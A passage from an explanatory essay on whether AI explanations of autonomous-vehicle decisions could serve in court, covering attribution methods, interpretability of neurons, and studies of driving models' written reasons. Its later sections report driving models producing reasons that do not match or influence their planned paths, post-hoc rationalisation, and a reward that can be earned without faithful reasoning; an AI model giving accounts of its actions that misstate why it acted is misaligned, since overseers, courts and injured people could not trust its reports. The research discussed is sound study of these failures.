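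*LIME* needs no access to the inside of the network. The program cuts the photograph into patches, makes many copies with random patches greyed out, and runs the network on each copy. It then fits a weighted sum that predicts the braking score from the patches that remain, with copies that resemble the original counting for more in the fit. Each patch's weight in the sum is its importance score. The result is a simple predictive rule of the kind the Harvard working group had in mind, so an engineer can test it.

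*SHAP* borrows a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing winnings among players who had cooperated. The players are now parts of the input, such as a pedestrian or a pair of brake lights, and the winnings are the braking score. Write *v(S)* for the score when only the cues in the set *S* are present. With *n* cues in all, the Shapley value of cue *j* is

*φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]*

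where the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *j*. In words, add the cues one at a time, note how much the score rises when *j* arrives, and average that rise over every possible order of arrival. Twenty cues already make more than a million combinations, so the software samples them. For photographs it typically blocks out groups of pixels.

### Two models with the same scores

Suppose a car is following another vehicle when a pedestrian steps into the road and the vehicle's brake lights come on. The car brakes hard, and someone behind it gets hurt. Here are the braking scores that two different models would give with each combination of cues:

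| Cues present | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Pedestrian only | 0.7 | 0.45 |
| Brake lights only | 0.6 | 0.35 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Two cues can be added in only two orders, so each cue's Shapley value is the average of two increases. In Model A, the pedestrian adds 0.6 when the scene is empty and 0.3 when brake lights are already present, which averages 0.45. In Model B, the pedestrian adds 0.35 and 0.55, which also averages 0.45. The brake lights add 0.5 and 0.2 in Model A, and 0.25 and 0.45 in Model B, so their Shapley value is 0.35 in both.

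An expert could truthfully report "pedestrian 0.45, brake lights 0.35" for either model. But without the pedestrian, Model A would have scored 0.6 and still braked, while Model B would have scored 0.35 and driven on. The pedestrian is therefore a but-for cause of the braking in Model B but not in Model A, and the same is true of the brake lights. Either cue alone was enough to make Model A brake, a situation where the but-for test itself works poorly, whereas Model B needed both. A judge would want to know which of these had happened, but she couldn't determine that from the scores.

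Averaging removes the information. For two cues, the Shapley values depend only on the top row, the bottom row and the difference between the two middle rows, so adding the same amount to both middle rows leaves the values unchanged. The values also divide up the whole rise from 0.1 to 0.9, whereas the judge cares about which side of 0.5 the score would have fallen on. Anyone who has calculated the Shapley values has already run the model without the pedestrian and could have reported that result.

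### What the impossibility theorem proves

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the problem in this example is much more general. Their theorem covers attribution methods that are both complete and linear. A method is *complete* if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline, as 0.45 and 0.35 add up to 0.9 minus 0.1. It is *linear* if, for any model that adds up separate functions of separate features, each feature gets the score it would have got on its own. The theorem covers SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which have both properties, but not plain gradients or LIME.

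The theorem also requires a rich class of models. Roughly, the class must include models that show any behaviour a user might want to detect near the input, but follow simple functions made of joined straight-line pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition. Finally, the baseline must include inputs outside the neighbourhood of the input, and a black image nearly always lies outside it.

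Now suppose a user wants to infer from a feature's score whether small changes to that feature would alter the output. Any rule for doing so has a *sensitivity*, its chance of noticing a feature that matters, and a *specificity*, its chance of clearing one that doesn't, both taken for the least favourable model in the class. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that

*specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity*

A coin toss achieves 0.5 and 0.5, so no rule based on the scores can guarantee anything better than a coin toss. The proof works by construction. Choose any behaviour near the input and any score you like. There is a model in the class that has both, because one can leave the function alone near the input and bend it somewhere between there and the baseline until the total comes out right. So there are pairs of models in which one ignores a feature, the other depends on it, and the feature gets the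 same score in both. (Models A and B illustrate this without being strict cases of it, since their cues are simply present or absent, and the theorem concerns features that vary continuously, like brightness.)

A score of zero is no safer to interpret than any other score. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who analysed cancer drug trials and took Shapley values near zero to mean that an entry criterion had no effect on the results. Suppose an oddly trained Model C scores 0.4 with neither cue, 0.1 with the pedestrian only, 0.4 with the brake lights only and 0.7 with both. The pedestrian lowers the score by 0.3 when added first and raises it by 0.3 when added after the brake lights, so the pedestrian's Shapley value is exactly zero. But without the pedestrian the car would not have braked. In the case of the plastic sheet, a company might offer a near-zero score for the cyclist as proof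 that her presence made no difference to the braking, but the score wouldn't prove that.

The theorem describes a worst case. It doesn't discredit scores that somebody has checked for a particular network, and all the common methods work for truly linear models. Networks trained on real data may also behave better than the ones in the proof, so Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments on eight standard datasets. They trained ten networks on each, changed one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range, and compared what happened with what the scores would have led a user to expect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing almost everywhere. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but on images every method was about as good as guessing.

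The theorem extends to groups of features, so it also covers the whole pedestrians a court would ask about. The methods might do better on pedestrians than on the single pixels tested in the image experiments, but Bilodeau and colleagues stress that nobody can know in advance whether a method will work for a given purpose without strong extra knowledge about the network and the data.

Their remedy is simple. They decide exactly what they want to know, then run the model enough times to find out. They proved that this works for detecting whether an output is sensitive to a feature, provided the output can't change too abruptly. In their example, they test whether a 5 per cent change in ten pixels moves the output by more than 1 per cent. About 20,000 runs would identify a sensitive model over 90 per cent of the time and never wrongly flag an insensitive one. The number of runs needed grows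 exponentially with the number of features tested, but courts usually ask coarser questions. To learn whether the car would have braked without the pedestrian, an engineer might need only a few dozen runs, each replacing her with a different stretch of empty road. Making those edited scenes realistic is likely to be harder than running them.

### Checking whether a map is faithful

No one can check a real network's heat map against a known correct answer, because engineers can mark where the pedestrian is in a photograph but not which parts of it the network used. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) points out that if the network depends on an object's surroundings, a faithful map will look misplaced, and a map that fits neatly over the object may be unfaithful. Jurors would probably trust the map that fits the object more than the one that looks misplaced.

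In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed an indirect check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They took a trained image classifier and replaced its weights with random numbers one layer at a time, starting from the output, and made a new map at each stage. A scrambled network recognises nothing, so a map that depends on what the network has learned ought to change. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Maps from guided backpropagation, another popular method at the time, hardly changed, which suggested that they mostly traced the edges in the photograph. They also ran a similar test using networks trained on shuffled labels.

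Other researchers then questioned the check. Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld argued in 2021 that the choice of pictures had confounded some of the results, and they got different results on their own simple tasks. Alexander Binder and colleagues showed in 2023 that strong signals in the earlier layers tend to stay strong when the layers above are scrambled, which limits how much even a good map should change. They also showed that uninformative, noise-like maps easily score well. Engineers still run the check. When the sign-language researchers scrambled the later part of their network, their Grad-CAM maps became nearly uniform, which counts as a pass. This shows that the maps aren't just tracing edges, but not whether they highlight the right part of the hand.

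*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) says that feature attribution and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a similar result from 2009, when neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis produced false signs of brain activity related to the people's emotions, because the researchers had not corrected for the number of comparisons they were making. The paper proposes treating every explanation as a statistical estimate, with a margin of uncertainty, and testing it against rival hypotheses. An opposing lawyer could start by asking what the same method produces for an untrained network.

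The *deletion test* is a more direct way to check a map. A program blanks out pixels, starting with those that have the highest scores, and records how quickly the output falls. If the map is faithful, the output should fall fast. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a paper on breast scans, reports that one group of researchers removed the high-scoring pixels, retrained the network on what was left, and found several attribution methods barely better than random rankings. It also describes later work showing that blanking pixels with a fixed value can distort the results. A photograph with blacked-out patches is unlike the images the network was trained on, so the output may fall because of the patches themselves.

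In *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift*, Florez-Zela (2026) ran deletion tests on one standard pedestrian detector, using driving footage from two public datasets, PIE and JAAD. The maps came mainly from D-RISE, which covers the image with thousands of random masks and records which ones weaken the detection. He measured the area under the falling curve, so a smaller number should mean a more faithful map. On PIE, the area averaged 0.083 for the third of pedestrians detected with the least confidence and 0.200 for the third detected with the most. The pattern was the same on JAAD.

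A weak detection starts with a low score, so the area under its curve is small whatever the map looks like. This makes the maps seem most faithful in the doubtful cases, which are the ones that matter for safety. The correlation between the strength of a detection and its faithfulness score was between 0.70 and 0.82. When Florez-Zela compared only detections of similar strength, the maps in the middle of the range were still less faithful on PIE than on JAAD, by 0.034 to 0.048, even though the detector and the method were the same. An expert who has validated a method on one collection of streets therefore can't assume that it works equally well on the street where the crash happened.

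D-RISE can explain a detection only if the detector makes one, and this limit matters more for crash cases than the study's more prominent findings. Florez-Zela sampled 6,000 pedestrians from each dataset, and the detector located 4,386 of them in PIE and 4,747 in JAAD closely enough to count. The study left out the rest, more than a fifth of each sample. A robotaxi's detector would do better than the small general-purpose one used here. Still, the Cruise robotaxi's software stopped tracking a woman two seconds before the car hit her, and a map of what the software did detect is a poor guide to why it lost track of her.

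Different attribution methods can also give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and most said they often encountered such conflicts. Krishna's group then compared six methods on four datasets and found that the methods often ranked different features as most important. When practitioners had to choose between explanations, they tended to rely on rules of thumb, such as picking their favourite method.

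Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. A gradient map shows how the system's output responds to a tiny change in the photograph, Integrated Gradients how it responds as the photograph fades in from black, and SHAP how it responds when whole parts are removed. Two maps can therefore differ and both be correct. This hardly helps a court, because each side can pick the method whose map suits its case. Someone could also tamper with the photograph to change the map. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* cites two studies in which changes that no person would notice had this effect.

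### What engineers get from the maps

People use heat maps mostly because an engineer can treat one as a hint, and a wrong hint wastes only an afternoon. In the best-known demonstration, from the 2016 paper that introduced LIME, Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using photographs in which the wolves stood in snow. Of 27 machine learning students who saw its predictions, 10 trusted it. After the students had also seen LIME's maps, which highlighted the snow, only 3 did.

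Steering networks may likewise come to depend on background objects instead of lane boundaries, as *Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering* (2025) notes. To adapt a network to Australian highways, the study tried mirroring the training images first, and used maps to check whether the network then depended more on the road features that matter for driving on the left. *TuringPAI* (2026) applies Integrated Gradients to the planned path of a driving model with seven cameras, and compares two designs for the part that processes images. In one scene, the newer design's map shows a stronger response around a vulnerable road user at the front left than the other design's map does. The paper says only that this "may indicate an additional visual cue", and such a comparison can't support much more than that.

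The best evidence that heat maps contain useful information about driving comes from Yang and colleagues. They studied three end-to-end planners, BridgeAD, UniAD and GenAD, on the 150 validation scenes of nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives with six camera views. Their method divides the images into small regions and looks for a set that passes two tests. The planner should plan nearly the same path when given only those regions, and a very different path when given everything except them. The second test resembles a but-for question because it checks whether removing something changes the decision.

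Yang and colleagues then measured how spread out the maps were, within each camera view and across all six, regardless of what they highlighted. They reasoned that a planner which depends heavily on one small area is fragile. They used three such measurements to try to predict whether the planned path would run into an obstacle in the recorded scene. Given one path that would and one that wouldn't, their predictions ranked the dangerous one as riskier about 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Predictions based on simple facts about the scene, such as the number of visible objects, were right between 55 and 64 per cent of the time. The result also held on scenes that the researchers had kept back, and was weaker with a cruder attribution method.

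An engineer could use this to decide which of a million recorded drives to look at first, but it would be little help to a judge, who has one drive and already knows that it ended badly. The statistic would also be wrong about nearly a quarter of such pairs, and it comes from planned paths in recorded scenes, which no real car followed. The maps do help to establish that a company could have found a fault before the crash. If its engineers did nothing after heat maps showed that their cars responded to shadows, a jury could hold that heavily against the company without knowing how faithful the maps were.

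### Reading the units inside the network

A heat map shows which parts of an image contributed to a score, but not what the network detected there. A bright patch on a plastic sheet is equally consistent with the network having detected a child, a solid obstacle or something moving fast. To find out which, researchers have to look at the numbers inside the network.

One approach tests for a concept that a person has chosen. An engineer collects scenes with and without a cyclist following closely, records the network's internal numbers for each, and trains a small classifier, called a *probe*, to tell the two groups apart. If the probe succeeds, the network contains information about the cyclist, though the planned path may not depend on it. Been Kim and colleagues extended this approach in 2018 with *concept activation vectors*, which measure whether shifting the internal numbers in the direction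 of a concept raises the output. But probing can only test for concepts that someone has thought of, and Méloux and colleagues also list it among the methods that can give plausible results for random networks.

The other approach tries to work out what each of the network's own units, often called neurons, responds to. For years this looked hopeless. One neuron in an early image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and many researchers concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron when they run short of neurons. They began training a second network, such as a *sparse autoencoder*, to separate those concepts, but then somebody had to check whether the second network was faithful to the first.

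In October 2026 Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, withdrew this view after having helped to establish it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the famous examples were misread and that most neurons in modern networks are understandable as they stand. Preliminary audits of a language model called Qwen3-32B counted each neuron's positive and negative responses separately. From these, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found fewer than 2 per cent of neurons interpretable.

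On this account, much of the apparent muddle comes from neurons that start by detecting one thing and later come to detect related things. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and concedes that the percentages depend on the chosen thresholds and on what counts as one thing.

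The reaction was mixed. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of leading models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks the essay stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026).

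More systematic evidence followed in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they studied in another Qwen model. A separate model then used each description to predict whether the neuron would fire on a given passage. It was right 95 per cent of the time, though the comparison was with random text, which makes the task easier. The researchers acknowledge that some neurons do respond to a mix of unrelated things.

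In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic examined what each neuron adds to a language model's output, as well as what makes it fire. One neuron added the name "John" both for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the texts that activated it hadn't mentioned John. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the sampled cases. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, so the knowledge is readable but spread across many of them.

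That spread makes a short account difficult. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a forum post by a pseudonymous researcher or group, reports how many neurons a model must keep at each step for its predictions to stay nearly as good. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest, even as the share of neurons fell. The post was inneratom-ai's first on the forum, and its figures measure general performance, so a particular decision may depend on far fewer neurons. inneratom-ai also credits earlier work by Transluce, a research lab, with showing that circuits of neurons can be both small and faithful. Even so, a witness could explain what each of 286,000 neurons does without helping a jury understand the model's decision.

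Researchers have started to use these readings to investigate incidents. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons helped an auditor find behaviours hidden in modified models, though they usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained for that task. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to understand networks completely and towards uses such as tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. Like crash investigations, this work often depends on finding which factors in the situation drove a decision. The late 2026 results come mainly from language models. Vision-language-action models have much in common with these, but a neuron in a network that plans paths may not be as easy to label as one that adds "John".

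Suppose engineers investigating why the car braked for the plastic sheet find a neuron that responds to child-sized figures near the kerb. They see that it fired for the sheet, switch it off in a rerun, and watch the car drive on. Few courts will ever get a better explanation of a network's decision, and it would be faithful, because the engineers tested it. It would be about as informative as the rule in Uber's software that held back the brakes for a second. But a lawyer could challenge the reason Uber's engineers gave for that rule, whereas nobody wrote the neuron or had a reason for it. The lawyer can question the people who chose the training data and the tests, but they may never have known that the neuron existed. Knowing what the neuron responds to also doesn't settle whether a careful driver would have braked that hard for that shape with a cyclist close behind.

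## Reasons written by the driving model itself

A vision-language-action model writes its reasons in ordinary English, so nobody has to interpret a heat map or label a neuron. If one had been driving the car that stopped for the plastic sheet, its log might contain "Stop for the child entering our lane". A judge could read this without an expert's help and ask whether a careful driver would have stopped for the same reason. This helps only if the written reason reflects why the car braked, and in 2025 and 2026 several research groups tested whether such reasons reflect why a model drives as it does.

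### Where the reasons come from

Researchers were putting driving into words before these models existed. In 2018 Jinkyu Kim and colleagues released BDD-X, a collection of driving videos with explanations written by people who had watched them, and used it to train a network that captioned a car's actions. Later projects, such as DriveGPT4, generated richer explanations automatically. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), which introduced the model of that name, criticises many of the resulting datasets. Some explanations only advise caution, and others mention irrelevant details such as sunny weather. Some cite events that hadn't yet happened when the driver acted, because whoever wrote them had seen the whole clip.

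NVIDIA therefore split the labelling into two stages. An annotator first watches the two seconds before a decision and marks whatever might have influenced it. The annotator then watches the next six seconds, picks what the driver did from a fixed list of actions, such as yielding, changing lane or stopping at a red light, and writes a sentence connecting the two. Language models such as GPT-5 do most of the labelling, and people check about a tenth of it. The procedure keeps future events out of the reasons, but the reasons are still an observer's, because nobody asked the drivers for theirs.

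Once trained, the model works in this order:

1. It converts the camera images and the car's recent movement into tokens.
2. It writes the reasoning trace, one token at a time.
3. A separate decoder starts from random numbers and refines them in ten steps into a path, which consists of 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature, one pair for each tenth of a second.

The decoder uses the network's internal numbers for the trace, but also those for the images and the movement. If *x* is everything the model takes in, *c* the text and *a* the path, then the model draws

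*c* from *p(c | x)*, and then *a* from *p(a | c, x)*

Because *x* also appears in the second expression, the network can learn to plan the path from the images without using the text. Some of this is unavoidable, because a sentence like "Yield to the cyclist" doesn't give the decoder enough information to steer the car.

How easily the path can bypass the text depends on the design. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, describe several:

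- *AutoVLA* writes the path in the same sequence as the text, using tokens that stand for small movements. The text is directly in front of the path when the model generates it.
- *Alpamayo-R1* and its successor *Alpamayo-1.5* have the separate decoder described above.
- *ORION* answers several rounds of questions about the scene and what to do. Its planner then receives a single embedding instead of the words.
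- *OmniDrive* has a planning component that doesn't use the generated reasoning at all, so its text is a caption.

NVIDIA also trained Alpamayo-R1 with rewards for good reasoning. One reward depends on how closely the trace agrees with the annotated one. Another is 1 if the manoeuvre in the text matches the manoeuvre in the path, and 0 otherwise. The paper reports that this training improved agreement between text and path by 37 per cent. But a model can earn the second reward either by basing the path on the text or by getting better at describing a path that the images have already determined.

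### The decoupling hypothesis

In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) proposed that the reasons a driving model writes are a by-product of training, and that its planned path comes mainly from simpler cues, such as the car's speed and recent positions. To test this *reasoning-planning decoupling hypothesis*, they built a dataset of about 50,000 scenes with matching explanations and trained versions of the same model with different parts missing.

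The version that wrote reasons got a planning score of 92.56 out of 100 for three-second paths, and the version without reasons got 92.58. A version with neither reasons nor camera images got 92.92. The score fell to 54.56 when Song and colleagues kept the reasons and images but removed the speed, recent positions and navigation goal.

The blind model scored as well as the sighted one partly because three seconds of ordinary driving are largely predictable from the seconds before, so most scenes gave the models little need to reason or even to look. Another experiment is more telling. The researchers mirrored the sideways part of the car's recorded movement, so that a car that had been moving left appeared to have been moving right. The planned path switched direction, but in every case they inspected by hand, the text still supported the original direction, which was correct for the scene.

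Song and colleagues had trained most of these models themselves. Manalu and colleagues wanted to know whether models that other groups had built and released behaved in the same way. They also objected that comparing differently trained models can't show whether one finished model's path depends on what its own text says. (Song and colleagues do report one test of this kind. They swapped in a contradictory decision from another scene, and the score barely moved, to 92.39.)

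### Editing the model's own words

Manalu and colleagues ran AutoVLA, ORION and the two Alpamayo models on recorded drives. They let each model write its trace, then altered the trace and had the model plan a path from it, keeping everything else the same. To alter a trace, they deleted the text, replaced it with meaningless filler of the same length, had a language model rewrite the decision ("nudge right" might become "nudge left"), negated the decision with a template, or pasted in a decision from another scene.

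Any change of wording can shift a path slightly, even if the meaning stays the same. So the researchers also paraphrased each trace and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

*effect of an edit = d(edit) − d(paraphrase)*

Here *d* is the average distance between the paths planned from the changed text and from the original text. For comparison, the researchers measured how far the path moved when they blanked out all the cameras. The table gives the effect of each edit as a percentage of that distance, calculated from their figures and rounded.

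| Model and dataset | Text deleted | Filler | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Decision from another scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19 | 17 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 26 | 17 | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7 | 8 | −1 | 4 | 1 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 7 | 1 | 15 | 3 | 2 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0 | 3 | 19 | 18 | 14 |

AutoVLA and ORION depend more on having some normal-looking text than on what the text says. Changing the decision stated in ORION's text moved its path no more than paraphrasing did. Of the four models, only Alpamayo-1.5 responded substantially to all three changes of meaning, and its largest effect was 19.46 per cent of the camera effect.

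Manalu and colleagues call this weak coupling, but the comparison with blanking the cameras may make it look weaker than it is, because blanking removes everything in view while the edit changes one sentence. Rewriting the decision moved the end of Alpamayo-1.5's path about 2.1 metres further than a paraphrase did, enough to determine whether a car hits a cyclist. Full coupling would also be undesirable. If the cameras show a truck on the left and someone has changed the text to "nudge left", a good driving model should not follow the text.

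The zero in the bottom row may matter more to a court. Deleting Alpamayo-1.5's trace moved the path about as much as rewording it. On average, the model drove much the same way with or without its reasons, although false reasons could push it off course. The trace would often fail the legal but-for test, because the car would often have done the same thing if the model had written nothing.

### Taking the named object out of the picture

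Manalu and colleagues also tested the link between the trace and the scene. They took the object that a model had named as its reason, such as a stopped truck, and used an image-editing model to erase it, along with its shadows and reflections, from every relevant camera frame. Five people rated samples of the edited frames for realism and clean removal, giving an average of 4.61 out of 5. The researchers prepared 157 such cases for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA, and discarded any in which signs of the object remained. Each model then wrote a new trace and planned a new path.

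In every case evaluated, the new trace no longer cited the removed object. This is evidence that the models weren't just producing stock phrases, because then they would presumably have kept mentioning trucks that weren't there. If someone erased the plastic sheet from the recording, a model like this would probably stop writing about a child.

The planned path didn't always change when the written reason did. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the truck gone, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but it planned nearly the same path as before. The paper doesn't report how often this happened, so it shows only that a change in the scene can affect the text and the path differently.

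### A nudge or a bend in the road

Manalu and colleagues took the scenes in which a model's unedited text committed the car to going left or right, and checked whether the planned path ended on that side. AutoVLA's path matched its text in 187 of 202 scenes on one dataset and 66 of 74 on the other. Alpamayo-1.5's path contradicted its text in 84 of 155 scenes, slightly worse than chance. Alpamayo-R1's path matched its text in 59 of 121.

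The measure ignores the shape of the road, so it can't support a lawyer's claim to a jury that a car does the opposite of what it says more than half the time. The models give each path relative to the direction the car is facing at the start, so "left" means left of a straight line running forward from the bonnet. Alpamayo's text is often about a *nudge*, which NVIDIA defines as a temporary shift to give an obstacle more room, usually within the lane.

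At 25 miles an hour, a car covers about 72 metres in the 6.4 seconds of a planned path. On a bend of radius *R*, it ends up roughly *s²/2R* to one side after travelling a distance *s*. A bend with a radius of 2.6 kilometres therefore moves the endpoint by a metre, enough to cancel a typical nudge, even though it turns the car by less than two degrees and most drivers wouldn't notice it. On a perfectly straight lane, a car that starts out pointing one degree off course would produce an even larger error. And because a nudge is temporary, the car may be back in the middle of the lane by the time the path ends.

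*Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) gives a clear example from Alpamayo-1.5 in which the car moved as the text described, but the endpoint measure would count a contradiction. The text described a nudge to the left around a trash bin, while the path ended 6.58 metres to the right because the lane bent that way. Relative to the middle of the lane, the car moved from 0.96 metres right to 0.54 metres left.

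The measure works much better for turns at junctions, where the endpoint moves far. AutoVLA's paths may include more such turns, since its "left" and "right" endpoints were typically about 7 metres apart. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction as input, so its text and its path may agree partly because both follow the instruction.

Bends in the road don't easily explain one of Manalu and colleagues' findings: the median endpoints of Alpamayo-1.5's "left" and "right" paths were only a centimetre apart. If bends in both directions roughly cancel out, real nudges should still have separated the medians, unless the cars had mostly returned to the middle of the lane. So there may well be a good deal of real contradiction among the 84 scenes, but nobody can tell how much without measuring each path against its lane.

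Yu and colleagues had people make this kind of comparison using video, lane position and a view from above. They collected 150 traces from Alpamayo-1.5 in simulated scenes reconstructed from real drives, and first set aside 50 as unreliable. Most of these misdescribed the scene, for example by treating a car in the next lane as the one ahead. In 26 of the remaining 100, the path did not carry out the stated manoeuvre. This 26 per cent is a better estimate than Manalu's of how often a sensible-sounding trace comes with a path that does something else. It is not a corrected version of Manalu's figure, because the two studies used different scenes and Yu and colleagues counted errors of speed as well as direction.

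Annotators judged 7 of the 26 mismatched paths unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that matched. A mismatch is therefore a useful warning, provided the monitor takes the lane into account. When Yu and colleagues gave a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, only the raw path, it found 18 of the 26 mismatches and raised 15 false alarms. When they added the path's position in the lane, it found 21 and raised 4 false alarms.

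### Agreement without influence

A trace can match the path perfectly without influencing it. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study from Uber's autonomous vehicle research group, found this in ORION. In simulated scenes built around a pedestrian, a stopped car, a traffic light or a stop sign, ORION's text agreed with its braking and accelerating in 74 to 100 per cent of measurements. Near the hazard, it generally agreed more often than Alpamayo's did.

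The researchers then took a text that had accompanied braking and inserted it while ORION was driving along an empty street. The planned distance shrank by an average of 0.44 metres. It shrank by 0.43 metres when they shuffled the words into nonsense, and by 0.85 metres when they replaced the whole text with the word "depicts", repeated. The text affected ORION's planner, but apparently not because of what it meant.

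Alpamayo-1.5 showed the reverse pattern. Its text agreed with its actions less often, partly because the model kept writing that the car should brake after it had slowed to a crawl. But the text did affect its driving. When Nguyen and colleagues inserted text about a car ahead into a drive along an empty street, the simulated vehicle travelled 20 metres less in 5.9 seconds. Text about a pedestrian reduced the distance by 15 metres. The researchers regard these effects as upper bounds, because Alpamayo had never been trained on the simulator's artificial images and may therefore have depended more on the text. They found that the text had less influence when the cameras showed something conspicuous.

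Both studies therefore find that the meaning of the text affects Alpamayo-1.5 more than it affects ORION or Alpamayo-R1. They attribute the difference from Alpamayo-R1 to the newer model's extra training on rewards. That may be right, though Nguyen and colleagues note that the newer model also has a stronger language model and more training data. In court, then, an expert can't assume that a finding about one model applies to another, or even to the previous version of the same model.

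### Useful reasons and faithful reasons

Developers may keep the written reasons even if they have little influence on a given path, because learning to write them can make a model drive better. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) calls reasoning that improves performance *functional* and distinguishes it from faithful reasoning. A model can have either without the other. Writing down "wet road, cyclist ahead" might help a student driver learn, even if the note isn't why they braked on a particular day.

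Foutter and colleagues used 200 driving scenes to test whether a model's driving and its written reasoning improve together. They compared an Alpamayo model before and after its reward-based training. An annotator judged whether the two versions' reasoning differed in substance and whether each version's reasoning fitted the scene. The researchers separately recorded which version planned the more accurate path. The later version often planned better paths even where its reasoning hadn't changed or had got worse, so better driving is poor evidence of better explanations.

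They then tried to train for better explanations directly. They divided each trace into a description of the scene, a justification and a named manoeuvre. In a strictly faithful model, each part would depend only on the one before it:

*image → scene → justification → manoeuvre → path*

Changing the manoeuvre from "keep lane" to "turn right" would then always produce a right turn. Testing this for every trace during training would be impractical, so Foutter and colleagues settled for checking consistency. They trained a second model, Pinocchio, to judge the four links in the chain and the link between justification and path. A trace passes only if all five are consistent.

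Pinocchio learned from labels produced by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which agreed with the majority of human annotators in 87 to 95 per cent of cases, depending on the pair. The researchers then used Pinocchio's verdicts as a reward in training a driving model. On about 20,000 scenes from Germany, the share of fully consistent outputs reached 61.4 per cent, compared with 43.4 per cent for a model rewarded only for accurate paths and 57.5 per cent for one whose reasoning a language model compared with reference answers. The average path error was 4.32 metres, slightly higher than the 4.17 metres with the path-only reward.

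The gains in consistency are substantial, but Gemini both supplied the labels for Pinocchio and scored the final results, so anything Gemini tends to miss would affect both the labels and the scores. There is much less evidence on rare hazards. Foutter and colleagues added fires, oncoming cars and falling cyclists to 66 scenes, and report that their model gave an appropriate response in both text and path 1.6 times as often as Alpamayo-1.5. The rates were 7.6 and 4.6 per cent, or about five scenes compared with three.

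Foutter and colleagues explain that if a model is faithful in their strict sense, its traces will pass all five checks. But passing doesn't prove that a model is faithful, because it can plan its path without using the text and still write a consistent account of it, which they call a post-hoc rationalisation. Other methods for making text and path agree have the same limit. *Commit2Drive* (2026) observes that they encourage consistency through training, whereas guarantees come mainly from rule-based components outside the driving model.

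### Taking the reasons from the planner

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Drive*, trace the problem to the training examples. In most datasets, the reasons are worked out after the drive. In *XCoT-VLA* (2026), for example, a program extracts the car's actions from its recorded path, several vision-language models suggest reasons that would fit them, and the most consistent suggestion becomes the training text. A model trained on this text learns to rationalise because its examples were made that way.

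Gao and colleagues used older, rule-based planners to get examples in which the stated reason had actually produced the movement. Such a planner generates several candidate paths, rejects those that fail its safety checks, scores the rest and picks the best. The researchers ran three of these planners in simulation and recorded their internal steps and chosen paths. A converter turned each record into text with four parts: the scene, the active constraint, the candidates considered and the decision. Any reason in the text for rejecting a path, such as coming too close to a cyclist, is therefore the reason the planner rejected it.

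They trained a model with 4 billion weights on about 77,000 examples from 520 driving scenarios. With three cameras, the average path error over three seconds fell from 0.47 metres without reasons to 0.26 metres with detailed ones, and the share of paths that missed by more than a set threshold fell from 8.3 to 6.4 per cent. With eight cameras, the error fell from 0.54 to 0.26 metres and the share of misses from 10.1 to 6.0 per cent. Shorter text that gave the decision but not how the planner reached it produced most of the improvement.

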